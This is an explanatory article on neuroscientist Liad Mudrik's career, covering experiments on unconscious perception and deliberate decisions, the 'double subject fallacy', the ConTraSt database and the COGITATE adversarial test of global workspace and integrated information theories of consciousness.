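# Liad Mudrik: a career in the science of consciousness

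## Training, posts and the questions behind the work

Liad Mudrik is a cognitive neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University who studies what conscious experience does for the person who has it, how the brain produces it, and how researchers could find out which theory of it is right. Mudrik also holds a doctorate in philosophy, and much of Mudrik's work draws on both fields.

Mudrik's career has focused on three problems. The first is how much the brain can do without awareness. Mudrik began studying this as a doctoral student, using pictures of scenes with an object out of place, and returned to it in a study of how people make decisions. Another is how to test rival theories of consciousness against each other, which is the work of COGITATE, an international consortium that Mudrik helps to lead. The most recent is how to judge whether an AI system is conscious, a question Mudrik has written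 about with philosophers and computer scientists.

These problems depend on one another. Testing a machine for consciousness requires some idea of what to look for. The available ideas come from theories about people, and those theories disagree, partly over what consciousness is for. One way to learn its function is to see what people can still do without it. In *Liad Mudrik*, a biography for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Mudrik starts from Immanuel Kant's claim that people have access only to the world of phenomena, the world as they experience it, and describes that world as the object of the research.

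### Consciousness and two theories of it

When a woman drinks coffee while standing on a moving bus, there is something it is like for her to taste the coffee. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Her brain also processes some stimuli unconsciously, which means that she does not experience them. For example, her inner ear registers small sways of the bus, and her brain uses those signals to correct her posture.

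The neural correlates of consciousness are the smallest set of brain events that together suffice for a particular experience, here the taste of the coffee. The set excludes the brain activity that lifts the cup and, presumably, the activity that lets her remark that the coffee is bitter, since she could have tasted it and kept quiet. In practice, the experience and the report are hard to separate because experimenters mostly learn what people experience by asking them, and so record the brain activity behind both.

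Two theories come up throughout Mudrik's work. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, the brain runs many specialised processes at once without awareness. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in the broadcast.

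Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, starts from the features of experience. Its proponents identify consciousness with a physical system's integrated cause-effect structure, which is roughly the way its parts constrain one another's past and future states beyond what the parts do separately. In humans, they locate that structure mainly in the back of the cortex.

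The two camps disagree about what makes a system conscious as well as where in the brain consciousness arises. On the first theory, consciousness depends on what a system does with information. On the second, it depends on how the system is physically put together, so two systems that do exactly the same job could differ in whether they are conscious. Mudrik has professional ties to both camps. Christof Koch, who ran the laboratory where Mudrik trained after the first doctorate, is a prominent supporter of IIT, and Dehaene advises the CIFAR programme that Mudrik now co-directs.

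### Two doctorates

Mudrik started out in Tel Aviv University's interdisciplinary programme for outstanding students, according to a conference biography from the Weizmann Institute. The CV on Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese register of researchers, lists a master's degree in psychology from 2004 to 2006 and both doctorates from 2006 to 2012. The records of the separate dissertations show that the dates for the doctorates are not quite exact.

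Mudrik's neuroscience doctorate, a joint degree from Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, examined the roles of attention and awareness when people look at a scene containing an object that does not fit. Mudrik's alumni page at the Hebrew University's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences (ELSC) lists Leon Deouell, now the center's director, as supervisor. Dominique Lamy, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, co-wrote the papers that came out of the thesis and may well have supervised it too, but the ELSC page lists only Deouell.

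This dissertation won the $10,000 Robert J. Glushko prize, given for work that reaches beyond any single field of cognitive science. Sources differ on the degree and the year. Tel Aviv University's staff profile links the prize to her philosophy degree, and her CV dates it to 2012 in one entry and 2013 in another. The Cognitive Science Society, which awards the prize, is the better authority. Its *Glushko Dissertation Prize* page lists Mudrik among the 2013 winners, for a 2011 thesis titled *Processing Visual Context Violations*.

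In a summary of *Processing Visual Context Violations* for the prize committee, Mudrik explains how an experimental thesis about odd pictures led to philosophy. To notice that an object does not belong in a scene, a viewer seemingly has to identify both and know what usually goes with what. Many theorists thought this kind of integration required consciousness. Mudrik's experiments suggested that it could happen without awareness, which raised the awkward question of what consciousness contributes if the brain can do this much without it. Later papers co-authored by Mudrik cast doubt on the result.

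Mudrik wrote that summary as a postdoctoral fellow in California, while still working on the philosophy doctorate. VIAF, an international library catalogue, lists a 2013 work by Mudrik called *The mind-body problem in neuroscience*, apparently the philosophy dissertation. The mind-body problem is the question of how a conscious mind relates to a physical body. The Weizmann Institute biography describes the dissertation as a "descriptive-deconstructive analysis" of that problem in neuroscience, meaning that it examined how neuroscientists handle the question. Mudrik told the prize committee that both doctorates aimed to understand how mind and brain are related, from different perspectives.

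### Posts, grants and CIFAR

Mudrik worked in Koch's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) from 2012 to 2015, with a fellowship of about $184,000 from the Human Frontier Science Program and an Israeli award for advancing women in science. In 2015 Mudrik joined Tel Aviv University's School of Psychological Sciences and Sagol School of Neuroscience as a lecturer, and became an associate professor in 2019.

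According to Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Liad Mudrik* page, her laboratory studies what consciousness is and what it does, the depth of unconscious processing, the role of consciousness in voluntary action, and how expectations and knowledge affect perception. Her CV lists grants on these topics. The Israel Science Foundation gave 1.1 million shekels from 2016 for a project on consciousness and integration, and the John Templeton Foundation gave $562,066 from 2019 for one on consciousness and free will. The Human Frontier Science Program gave $300,000 for research on conscious and unconscious processing in real-life conditions, rather than with the flat images on a screen used in most laboratory studies. The European Union gave a further €1.5 million in 2022, according to press coverage collected on the Mudrik Lab's website.

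Mudrik was a member of the Israel Young Academy from 2019 to 2023, according to the biography in Mudrik Lab's *The Team*, and became a CIFAR Tanenbaum Fellow in 2021. Mishkenot Sha'ananim, a cultural centre in Jerusalem, introduced Mudrik as a journalist on the radio station Galei Tzahal and host of its programme *Broadcasted University*.

CIFAR's *Brain, Mind & Consciousness* programme brings together neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. It now has three co-directors: Mudrik, the philosopher Tim Bayne of Monash University and the neuroscientist Anil Seth of the University of Sussex. Mudrik became a co-director some time between June 2024, when *How does the brain give rise to the mind?* (Irving, 2024) still described the neuroscientist Adrian Owen as one of two co-directors, and May 2025, by which time CIFAR's French-language biography gave Mudrik the title.

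### "Me and My Brain"

Mudrik's interest in how neuroscientists talk about the mind also led to a paper with Uri Maoz, a neuroscientist now at Chapman University. They were presenting versions of it by 2009, well before either had finished a doctorate, and published it five years later. In *Me & My Brain*, Mudrik and Maoz (2014) describe what they call the double subject fallacy, the mistake of treating the brain and the whole person as two independent subjects who can be in different psychological states at the same time and even interact with each other. Their example is "my brain knew before I did." They found such sentences in prominent peer-reviewed articles as well as in popular books.

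That sentence is odd in two ways, and Mudrik and Maoz target only one of them. The first is that it describes a brain as knowing something. The neurophysiologist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker had already objected to this way of talking, which they call the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). In their view, people know things, and it makes no more sense to say that a person's brain knows something than to say that the person's hand does.

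Mudrik's argument does not depend on Bennett and Hacker being right. Even if brains can know, want and lie, the sentence still contains an "I" who did not know, and it is unclear who that is. Mudrik (2009) makes this point in a review of *Welcome to your brain*, a popular book by Sandra Aamodt and Sam Wang, which claims that "your brain lies to you". Mudrik argues that if the brain is the one with the beliefs and intentions, there is nobody else for it to lie to.

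René Descartes's dualism held that mind and body are two different things, and most neuroscientists say they reject it. As materialists, they accept that no mental difference can exist without a difference in the brain. If a person and the person's brain held different beliefs at the same time, that rule would require two different neural states, one belonging to the brain and one to the person, but there is only one brain. Anyone who means such a claim literally has therefore added a second subject that materialism has no room for. The brain has taken over the properties people once gave to the soul, and a self still exists beside it. Mudrik notes that a real dualist could not accept this picture either, since the soul would already be the person and would need no extra "me". Mudrik and Maoz call the result "closet dualism" because the writers who fall into it mostly profess the opposite.

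The neuroscientist Chris Frith, whom Mudrik quotes, admits that he sometimes sounds like a dualist. He defends the habit on the grounds that most of what the brain does never reaches consciousness, so this is what the experience is like. Mudrik answers that such phrases don't work even as figures of speech, because a working metaphor explains one thing by borrowing the features of another, and these don't. For example, Aamodt and Wang write that dieters who eat cake in tiny bites from someone else's plate are falling for their brain's lies. It would be just as clear to write that the dieters are fooling themselves. Neither version explains how self-deception or hunger works, though the first sounds as if it does.

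Frith still has a point, because I-and-my-brain talk is a clumsy way to report something true. *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?* (2019), a follow-up paper by Maoz, Sita and colleagues with Mudrik as senior author, practically concedes this by showing how easily a writer can repair such sentences. "The brain knows our decisions before we do" becomes a statement that decision processes run unconsciously before people have conscious access to them. The new sentence keeps whatever finding lay behind the original but drops the suggestion that something other than the person made the decision, which popular arguments against free will rely on heavily.

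Mudrik has continued to defend a role for philosophy alongside laboratory work. Buccella, Maoz and Mudrik (2024) welcome the use of neuroscience in the philosophy of mind but argue against trying to replace philosophy with it.

Mudrik and Maoz had also suspected that the double subject fallacy might do practical harm by making people more lenient towards a defendant whose "brain made him do it". Maoz and colleagues tested this by giving 609 online participants a case in which a man called Jim hits someone with his car. All the participants read that a brain area associated with aggression was unusually active in Jim. In half the versions, Jim's brain gave him aggressive feelings and he struggled with his brain. In the others, he had the feelings and struggled with himself. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Jim's guilt at 4.28 with the double-subject wording and 4.56 without it, a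 small but statistically significant difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.036). A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, was inconclusive, and the wording made no difference to the prison sentences that participants recommended.

The researchers then ran two larger preregistered experiments, publishing their predictions and analysis plans before the results were known. One used a new case about a falling flower pot, with 1,794 participants, and the other repeated the car case with 1,810. Neither showed the effect, and the Bayesian analyses now gave strong evidence that it did not exist. Maoz and colleagues reported that the results challenged their own earlier suggestion, and presented the first experiment as an example of how a false positive can mislead. The results do not affect the conceptual argument, because the participants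 judged Jim's guilt and nobody asked them what they took the neuroscience to mean.

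## Experiments on perception and decisions without awareness

For her thesis experiments, Mudrik needed people to look at a picture without seeing it. She used continuous flash suppression, which hides an image shown to one eye by flashing changing patterns to the other. Koch and the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya had developed the method some years before Mudrik joined Koch's laboratory.

*Demo 1*, an online version of one of Tsuchiya and Koch's experiments, lets anyone try it with a red filter over one eye and a blue one over the other. One eye gets a still picture of stripes, and the other gets a new patchwork of shapes every 100 milliseconds. Most people see only the patchwork for a long time, although the stripes are there throughout and become visible at once if the viewer closes the eye that gets the patchwork. If the viewer stops the flashing, new patterns no longer keep the patchwork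 dominant, and the two images start to alternate every few seconds. This is ordinary binocular rivalry, which happens whenever the two eyes receive images that don't fit together.

### The potato and the bottle

A suppressed picture eventually breaks through into awareness. In *Integration without awareness* (2011), Mudrik, Breska and colleagues measured how long this took for normal scenes and for scenes with one object out of place. Mudrik's summary of the thesis gives the example of a man drinking from a potato rather than a bottle. The odd scenes broke through faster.

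Mudrik and colleagues reasoned that the brain must have distinguished the two kinds of scene while both were still invisible. Neither a potato nor a man drinking is odd in itself, so the brain must have related the two. The researchers concluded that the brain can relate an object to its background without awareness of either.

Odd scenes may break through sooner simply because they are easier to spot. Researchers who time breakthroughs usually check for this with a control condition in which both eyes receive the same mixture of picture and patterns, and the picture gradually fades in. If odd scenes are easier to spot, people should notice them sooner in this condition too. An advantage that appears only under suppression seems to come from the period when the picture was hidden.

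The result mattered because it went against the common view that integration needs consciousness. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Discover We've Been Underestimating the Unconscious Mind*, most researchers at the time thought unconscious processing could take in only one object or word at a time. GNWT gives a reason for such a limit, because in that theory separate processes need the broadcast to share their results. The result challenges IIT less directly, because IIT makes no prediction about what consciousness does for thought or behaviour.

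Mudrik and colleagues suggested that awareness might instead be needed for dealing with novel situations. Ciência Vitae lists a 2012 book by Mudrik, Deouell and Lamy titled *Novelty, not integration*, so they evidently favoured this answer for a while. In a more guarded 2014 review, *Information integration without awareness*, Mudrik, Faivre and Koch wrote that the brain could combine some information without awareness, but only over short stretches of space or time, when the association was simple, or when the person had first learned it consciously. The scene result could just about fit within those limits, since people drinking from bottles are a familiar sight.

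### How the claim fared

Breakthrough times are hard to interpret because they are measured up to the participant's key press. They include the period when the picture is fully hidden, a moment when parts of it are already visible, and the time the person takes to decide that something is there and respond. An odd object could speed up any of the steps after the picture starts to show. Someone who glimpses half a potato next to a face may look harder or press sooner, which would give the odd scene a shorter breakthrough time without any unconscious processing.

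The control condition doesn't fully deal with this, because a picture that fades in smoothly is not much like one that breaks through in patches at unpredictable moments. *On the use of continuous flash suppression* (Yang, Brascamp and colleagues, 2014) criticised both the visible controls in such studies and the ways researchers checked that participants were unaware. Mudrik now accepts the general point. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues, 2025), on which Mudrik is senior author, states that researchers largely no longer take breakthrough times as evidence of unconscious processing.

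Researchers can instead keep the picture hidden and look for its effect on how people respond to something visible, but people who cannot identify the picture may still be partly aware of it. Earlier studies had found that a hidden face could influence responses to a later one even when participants could not say whose face it was. In 2016, Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv, Faivre, Mudrik and Koch found this effect only when participants had consciously seen some simpler feature of the hidden face, such as its colour or location. When participants had seen nothing, there was no sign that the brain had processed the face's identity. Participants in the earlier studies may therefore have been partly aware of the face, which a question about identity alone would have missed.

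In the same year, in *Scene Integration Without Awareness*, Moors and colleagues (2016) repeated the scene experiment and tried to rule out simple visual differences between the normal and odd pictures as an explanation. Across three experiments, they found no convincing evidence that odd scenes broke through faster.

That left one other finding in favour of unconscious scene processing, also from Mudrik. In *Differential processing of invisible congruent and incongruent scenes* (2013), Mudrik and Koch hid scenes by masking, which means showing a picture very briefly and following it with another image before the viewer can make it out. One scene showed a man pouring coffee into a mug, and its odd counterpart showed him pouring it into a roll of toilet paper. Participants then saw a second, visible scene and judged as fast as they could whether it made sense. They were slower after an invisible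 odd scene than after an invisible normal one.

Biderman and Mudrik (2017), in *Evidence for Implicit—But Not Unconscious—Processing of Object-Scene Relations*, tried to reproduce this and could not. Their Bayesian analysis gave evidence that the effect was absent, which is a stronger result than failing to find it. A narrower effect did hold up, in that odd scenes people briefly saw still took longer to process, even when they didn't notice anything odd about them. The title calls this processing "implicit" but not "unconscious" because people saw the picture but were unaware of its influence.

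Palgi and colleagues then simplified the question by using pairs of objects. Some pairs were related, like a camera and a tripod, and others were not, like fireworks and chewing gum. Each pair appeared for about 30 milliseconds. The researchers could make a pair visible without showing it for longer by increasing the gap before the mask from 10 or 17 milliseconds to 200.

In the first experiment, 12 people saw one pair of objects clearly and then judged whether the objects in a second pair were related. They took 1,419 milliseconds on average when both pairs were of the same type (both related or both unrelated) and 1,583 when the types differed. In the second experiment, 25 people did the task with the first pair hidden, and they averaged 1,415 milliseconds when the types matched and 1,414 when they differed. The Bayes factor of 0.029 means these data were about 34 times as likely if the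 hidden pair had no effect as if it had one.

Reaction times might be too coarse a measure to detect a faint unconscious effect, so three further experiments recorded electrical activity from the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers looked for the N400, a response that peaks around 400 milliseconds after a stimulus and is stronger when the stimulus's meaning doesn't fit the context. They found no N400 difference in 24 people shown hidden pairs. To make an effect easier to detect, they then recruited 45 people, chose the most strongly related and unrelated pairs, and weakened the mask. These participants were very slightly better than chance at telling related from unrelated pairs, so they may have picked up a little information. The N400 still showed no difference, and the data were about 12 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The difference was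 clear in 12 people who saw the pairs.

These results don't prove that relating two things requires consciousness, because the experiments don't isolate that step. Palgi and colleagues point out that the brain may have failed to identify the hidden objects, or may have been unable to handle two of them at once. The pairs were also new to the participants, whereas some studies that reported unconscious effects first let people see the stimuli. To attribute the failure to integration, an experiment would have to show that the brain processed each hidden object but still didn't relate them to each other.

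Most of the laboratory's other recent results are consistent with this. Liad Mudrik lab's *Publications* page lists two from 2024: a failed replication of the claim that people can follow arithmetic rules unconsciously, and a study concluding that context helps people recognise ambiguous objects only when they are aware of it. In at least one exception, a 2020 paper by Biderman, Shir and Mudrik reported that hidden context can influence whether people read an ambiguous shape as the letter "B" or the number "13". The brain evidently does some processing of pictures people can't see, but there is no longer good evidence for the 2011 claim that it grasps whole scenes without awareness. Mudrik did a good deal of the work that undermined that claim.

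### Checking that people really did not see

Many experiments in this field depend on showing that participants were unaware of the stimulus. In a subjective test, participants report how clearly they saw it. In an objective test, they guess something about it, such as whether a face was male or female, and researchers check whether they beat chance. Subjective tests are unreliable because people differ in how much they have to see before they say they saw something. Objective tests often have too few trials. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis of 12 studies that had used an average of 335 trials to look for an unconscious effect and only 82 to check for awareness.

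Suppose a participant sees just enough to answer correctly 55% of the time, where blind guessing would give 50%. In a test of 80 trials, this person has about a one in five chance of scoring 50% or less by bad luck. After such a score, a researcher who discards everyone above chance will keep this participant as "unaware", and whatever the participant consciously saw can produce an effect that looks unconscious. With 800 trials, the chance of the same mistake would be about one in 400. Statisticians call the problem regression to the mean, because people selected for an unusually low score on one noisy measure tend to score closer to average on the next. It can create false positives even in a study that looks careful at every step. It does not threaten the null results of Palgi and colleagues, because they found no effect that needed explaining.

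Stockart and colleagues were 32 researchers with different views of consciousness, including Mudrik, Lamy and Deouell from the 2011 study. They held three meetings and voted on how to run such experiments, keeping only recommendations that at least two thirds supported. Behavioral and Brain Sciences published their ten recommendations online in July 2025, along with nine questions on which they could not agree. Among other things, they recommend using both kinds of test, on every trial where possible, and asking the objective question about the same feature that supposedly has the unconscious effect. They also want researchers to show that misclassified participants could not have produced the results.

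The group voted on which trials should count as unaware. The most popular subjective scale runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" to a clear image, and 85% of the group thought that trials rated "brief glimpse" should not count. The minority replied that someone can glimpse a flicker without seeing the face or number that the experiment is about, so excluding those trials would hide real unconscious processing. In the commentary *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, the philosopher Ian Phillips welcomes most of the group's recommendations but argues that such disagreements would survive even if everyone followed them, because they come from the theories. That seems right about the glimpses but less true of the scene effect, where better-controlled experiments did change the minds of people who had reported it.

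Mudrik's laboratory has also built UnconTrust, a public database where researchers can compare the methods and results of more than 350 experiments on unconscious processing. It is a companion to ConTraSt, the laboratory's database of experiments on theories of consciousness.

Other projects try to move beyond flat pictures on a screen. Korisky, Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2018), in *"Real-life" continuous flash suppression*, used augmented-reality goggles to keep participants from seeing real three-dimensional objects in front of them. In a virtual-reality experiment described on the *Research Projects* page of Mudrik's lab, participants repeatedly failed to notice pictures on billboards, even though the experimenters asked about them after every trial. This is inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Experimenters can normally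 produce it only once per person, because the first question alerts participants to what they missed, so an experiment that repeats it many times can collect far more data.

### Choices that matter and choices that don't

Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s led to a bolder claim, that the unconscious brain makes people's decisions for them. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to report when they had consciously decided to do so. The readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity recorded before a voluntary movement, began before the reported decision. Libet interpreted this as a sign that an unconscious decision had already started the movement, and many people concluded that conscious will comes too late to matter. Findings like this are behind statements such as "the brain knows our decisions before we do", which Mudrik and Maoz had objected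 to on other grounds.

Libet's participants chose when to move their wrists, a choice that had no consequences. Debates about free will and moral responsibility usually concern choices made for reasons, such as whether to help a friend or hurt a stranger. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, including Koch and Mudrik, asked whether the readiness potential appears before those choices too.

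The researchers recruited 20 people who were active in their communities and analysed data from 18. Participants first rated 50 real non-profit organisations, including groups on opposite sides of disputes such as abortion and gun control, by how much they would like to support each with a $1,000 donation. They then saw the organisations in pairs and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In some blocks they chose which organisation would get $1,000, while in others each would get $500 whichever key they pressed. A lottery at the end selected some of these donations to be made, and the researchers gave participants a signed commitment to pay. The screen and the movement were the same in both conditions, and occasional memory questions kept participants reading the names when their choice made no difference.

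Participants took 2.33 seconds on average to choose when the donation depended on their choice and 0.99 seconds when it did not. Their choices matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time in the first case and 52% of the time, close to chance, in the second.

A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices. The average signal in the last half second before the deliberate choices did not differ significantly from zero. Of the 18 participants, 14 showed the characteristic slope for arbitrary choices and 5 showed it for deliberate ones. A different signal, which reflects the motor cortex preparing to move one particular hand, was about the same in both conditions, so the missing build-up was not simply a failure to prepare a movement.

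The deliberate choices took more than twice as long as the arbitrary ones, which might have explained the difference in the readiness potential. But the difference remained when the researchers compared each person's fastest deliberate choices with the same person's slowest arbitrary ones, which cut the time gap to 0.23 seconds. They also considered whether a familiar name might act as a cue, so that people who saw a favourite charity on the right pressed right without making a real decision. This seems unlikely, because people were slower when they liked the two organisations about equally, as one would expect if they were weighing them up, and they could hardly have memorised an answer for each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

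It is harder to tell whether the readiness potential was absent before deliberate choices or only smaller. The first Bayesian analysis of these choices was inconclusive. A second, which measured the signal against a baseline just before the movement, gave a Bayes factor of 0.332, barely under the one third that researchers conventionally take as evidence for no effect. Maoz and colleagues had also chosen their sample size to detect a readiness potential about half as large as one in an earlier study, and with 18 people they could easily have missed a much weaker one. They think absence is the best reading of all their analyses together but allow that the signal may be only "strongly diminished". Their wording is safer than that of the laboratory's research page, which says without this qualification that the potential appears only before arbitrary decisions.

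To explain the difference, the researchers extended a model by the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues, in which the readiness potential is not a decision at all. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and when it happens to reach a threshold, the person moves. In each small time step Δt, the accumulated activity *x* changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise,

where *I* is a steady push towards acting and *k* is a leak that pulls *x* back as it grows. EEG researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them. In the model this means selecting stretches of activity that ended at the threshold, and their average is a slow rise that looks like preparation. The decision comes only when the activity crosses the threshold, so the start of the rise doesn't mark an earlier, unconscious choice.

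Maoz and colleagues added a second process, driven by how much the person values each option. In their simulation of easy deliberate choices, the push was 0.23 towards the preferred organisation and 0.06 towards the other. For easy arbitrary choices, the pushes were almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was nearly three times as strong, so chance largely settled the outcome. The simulation produced a readiness potential for arbitrary choices and only a slight slope for deliberate ones, much like the recordings. This result was partly built in, because the researchers had assumed that the noisy process beneath the electrode does not trigger deliberate choices. The match shows that their explanation could work, but they don't claim it is the only one.

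Even if Libet was right about wrist movements, the study means that nobody can assume his argument against free will also applies when people choose for reasons. Anyone who wants to extend it to those choices now has to show that some other brain signal plays the role of the readiness potential. The study gives no positive evidence that consciousness causes deliberate choices. The researchers did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, partly because watching a clock can itself change the readiness potential. They also expect that other unconscious brain activity precedes deliberate decisions, and write that denying this would imply dualism.

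## Testing rival theories of consciousness against each other

By about 2020, supporters of each leading theory of consciousness could cite many experiments in its favour, even though the theories contradict one another. Mudrik and three colleagues studied those experiments to find out how this had happened.

### A database of 412 experiments

*The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (2022), by Yaron, Melloni, Pitts and Mudrik, covers GNWT, IIT, higher-order theories and recurrent processing theory. According to higher-order theories, a perception becomes conscious when the brain also represents itself as having it. According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness arises from feedback loops between sensory areas. The researchers searched for papers from 2001 to 2019 that interpreted brain data in light of at least one of these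 theories. Of the 6,938 records they found, 365 qualified, and these papers reported 412 experiments.

They coded each experiment's methods, stimuli, findings and theoretical interpretation. They took the findings and interpretations as reported, because judging them would have introduced their own views into the database.

Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory. About a third were designed to test a theory's prediction, and 7% tested predictions of more than one theory. In another 41%, researchers brought in a theory only when discussing their results, and these experiments challenged theories less often. In a commentary on the database, the psychologist Axel Cleeremans noted that there was almost no dialogue between the theories (*Theory as adversarial collaboration*).

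The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases, to predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory it would support. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 68% for guesses based on how common each outcome was. The most predictive feature was whether an experiment compared states of consciousness, such as waking and anaesthesia, or contents, such as seeing a face and missing it. Of the experiments supporting IIT, 79% studied states, while 73% of those supporting GNWT studied contents.

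An advantage of 12 percentage points is real but modest, and much of it may come from the camps studying different things. When the researchers analysed state and content experiments separately, methods predicted the supported theory weakly or not at all, though each analysis also had fewer experiments.

The timings are harder to explain away. In experiments designed to test GNWT, which predicts that consciousness arises late, the neural signs of consciousness appeared an average of 340 milliseconds after the stimulus. In experiments designed to test recurrent processing theory, which predicts that it arises early, the average was 228 milliseconds.

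### A test that either side could fail

In an adversarial collaboration, proponents of rival theories agree in advance on the experiments and on which results would count against each theory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method, and COGITATE applies it to GNWT and IIT. Mudrik leads the project with the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni of the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics and Michael Pitts of Reed College. They began planning it in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025), and the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded it.

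Dehaene represented GNWT, and Tononi, Koch and the neurologist Melanie Boly represented IIT. Before the final analyses, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the predictions that these theorists endorsed. Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data without the theorists. This separation was more important because Mudrik had trained with Koch.

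Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the first experiment in Nature, with Mudrik among the senior authors. It had 256 participants:

- 120 had functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity well but is slow, because it relies on changes in blood oxygen.
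- 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields with precise timing but locates their sources less well.
- 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. These recordings are precise in both respects, but only where a patient happens to have electrodes.

The researchers refined their methods on a third of the fMRI and MEG data and ran the reported tests on the rest. They did not split the intracranial data, which are much harder to collect.

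Before each block of trials, participants learned two targets, such as a particular letter and a particular made-up character, and then pressed a button whenever either appeared. They could ignore the faces and objects that also appeared. Every picture was easy to see and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The ignored pictures were especially useful because participants saw them without having to respond, so the brain activity was less likely to reflect a decision or a button press.

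Participants saw every picture, so the experiment could not show which brain activity produces consciousness. The same activity might also occur when a picture goes unseen. But the experiment could still count against a theory, because a brain process that is necessary for conscious vision should be present when someone clearly sees a face.

### A face shown for 1.5 seconds

Suppose a participant is watching for her two targets when a face turned to the left appears for 1.5 seconds. Throughout, she sees that it is a face, whose face it is and which way it is turned. GNWT and IIT predict different brain activity during that time.

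Researchers can test whether a brain area carries information about what a person sees, such as a face, by training a classifier on activity from that area and testing it on new trials. This method is called decoding. GNWT predicts that the information reaches the prefrontal cortex. IIT predicts that decoding works best from the back of the cortex and that adding prefrontal activity does not improve it. A theory passed only if researchers could decode both category (such as face or object) and orientation (left, right or front) from the area it predicted.

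The classifier distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using data from the intracranial electrodes at the back of the cortex, and with about 70% accuracy using data from those in the prefrontal cortex. Chance accuracy was 50%. A classifier trained on brain activity from pictures that participants could ignore also worked when those categories mattered to the task, so the information did not depend on the task.

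Orientation, by contrast, could be decoded from the back of the cortex with about 95% accuracy, against 33% for guessing, but neither the electrodes nor fMRI detected it in the prefrontal cortex. MEG decoding there reached 35%, and even that may have been signal leaking from further back. The prefrontal cortex apparently carried the information that there was a face but not which way it was turned, although the participant saw both. As IIT predicted, adding prefrontal activity did not improve decoding. This test was non-critical for IIT, however, because the theory concerns the information a system has for itself, which may differ from what an outside observer can decode.

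**How long the activity lasts.** IIT predicts activity in the back of the cortex for the full 1.5 seconds that the face is on screen. GNWT predicts a burst of prefrontal activity, called ignition, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears, and another after it disappears, when the workspace updates to the blank screen. Between the bursts, the brain could hold the information without continuous firing, for instance through temporary changes in the strength of connections between neurons, so the experience could still be continuous.

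In the back of the cortex, only 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 recorded a sustained response. The information that the picture was a face rather than an object lasted throughout, but information about its orientation faded after half a second, and the researchers found no lasting information about whose face it was. IIT still passed because the agreed rules required only one feature to last.

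In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes recorded a response when pictures appeared. None recorded the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. An exploratory analysis found one electrode with a similar pattern, but the responses came too early. The method was able to detect the predicted pattern, since it did so in 10 electrodes in visual areas.

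**Which areas synchronise.** IIT predicts that areas specialised for faces stay synchronised with early visual areas, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, for as long as the face is visible. GNWT predicts brief synchrony between the face areas and the prefrontal cortex. The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency. If θ*ⱼ* is the gap between the rhythms at two sites on trial *j*, researchers average

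cos(θ*ⱼ* − θ*ₖ*)

over all pairs of trials *j* and *k*. The result is 1 if one site always lags the other by the same amount, and close to 0 if the lag varies at random.

This measure supported neither theory. The synchrony the researchers found was early, brief and limited to slow rhythms, and mostly reflected both sites responding when the picture appeared. They then tried an exploratory measure of whether signal strength at two sites rises and falls together. It linked the face areas to the prefrontal cortex at about the time GNWT predicts, but showed little sign of a link between the face areas and early visual areas. Only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the lack of a clear link there is weak evidence against IIT.

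The consortium declined to name a winner. It considered the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, and the lack of ignition when the picture disappeared the most substantial challenge to GNWT. The result against GNWT is more secure. Sparse electrode coverage could explain the missing synchrony, but it is less likely to explain the missing ignition, because the prefrontal electrodes recorded strong responses when the same pictures appeared.

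### Replies and objections

Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted that the results did not support IIT's prediction about synchrony, but argued that the results corroborated IIT's overall claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness, without prefrontal involvement or broadcasting. Their argument goes too far, because the participants' prefrontal cortices were working and carried some information about the pictures. The experiment therefore could not show what people would experience without them.

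On the GNWT side, the preprint *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* stresses that ignition did follow the appearance of a picture, however long it was shown. It gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, wider than the 300 to 500 that COGITATE tested.

The argument about the missing second ignition depends on a condition in the 2023 protocol, which predicted a second ignition when the picture disappeared only "if this offset is consciously detected". Participants responded only to targets, so their responses don't show whether they noticed each picture disappear. But as Ferrante and colleagues point out, the change to a blank screen clearly altered what participants experienced, and the workspace should have registered it somehow. It is hard to believe that participants regularly failed to notice a picture vanishing from the centre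 of their vision.

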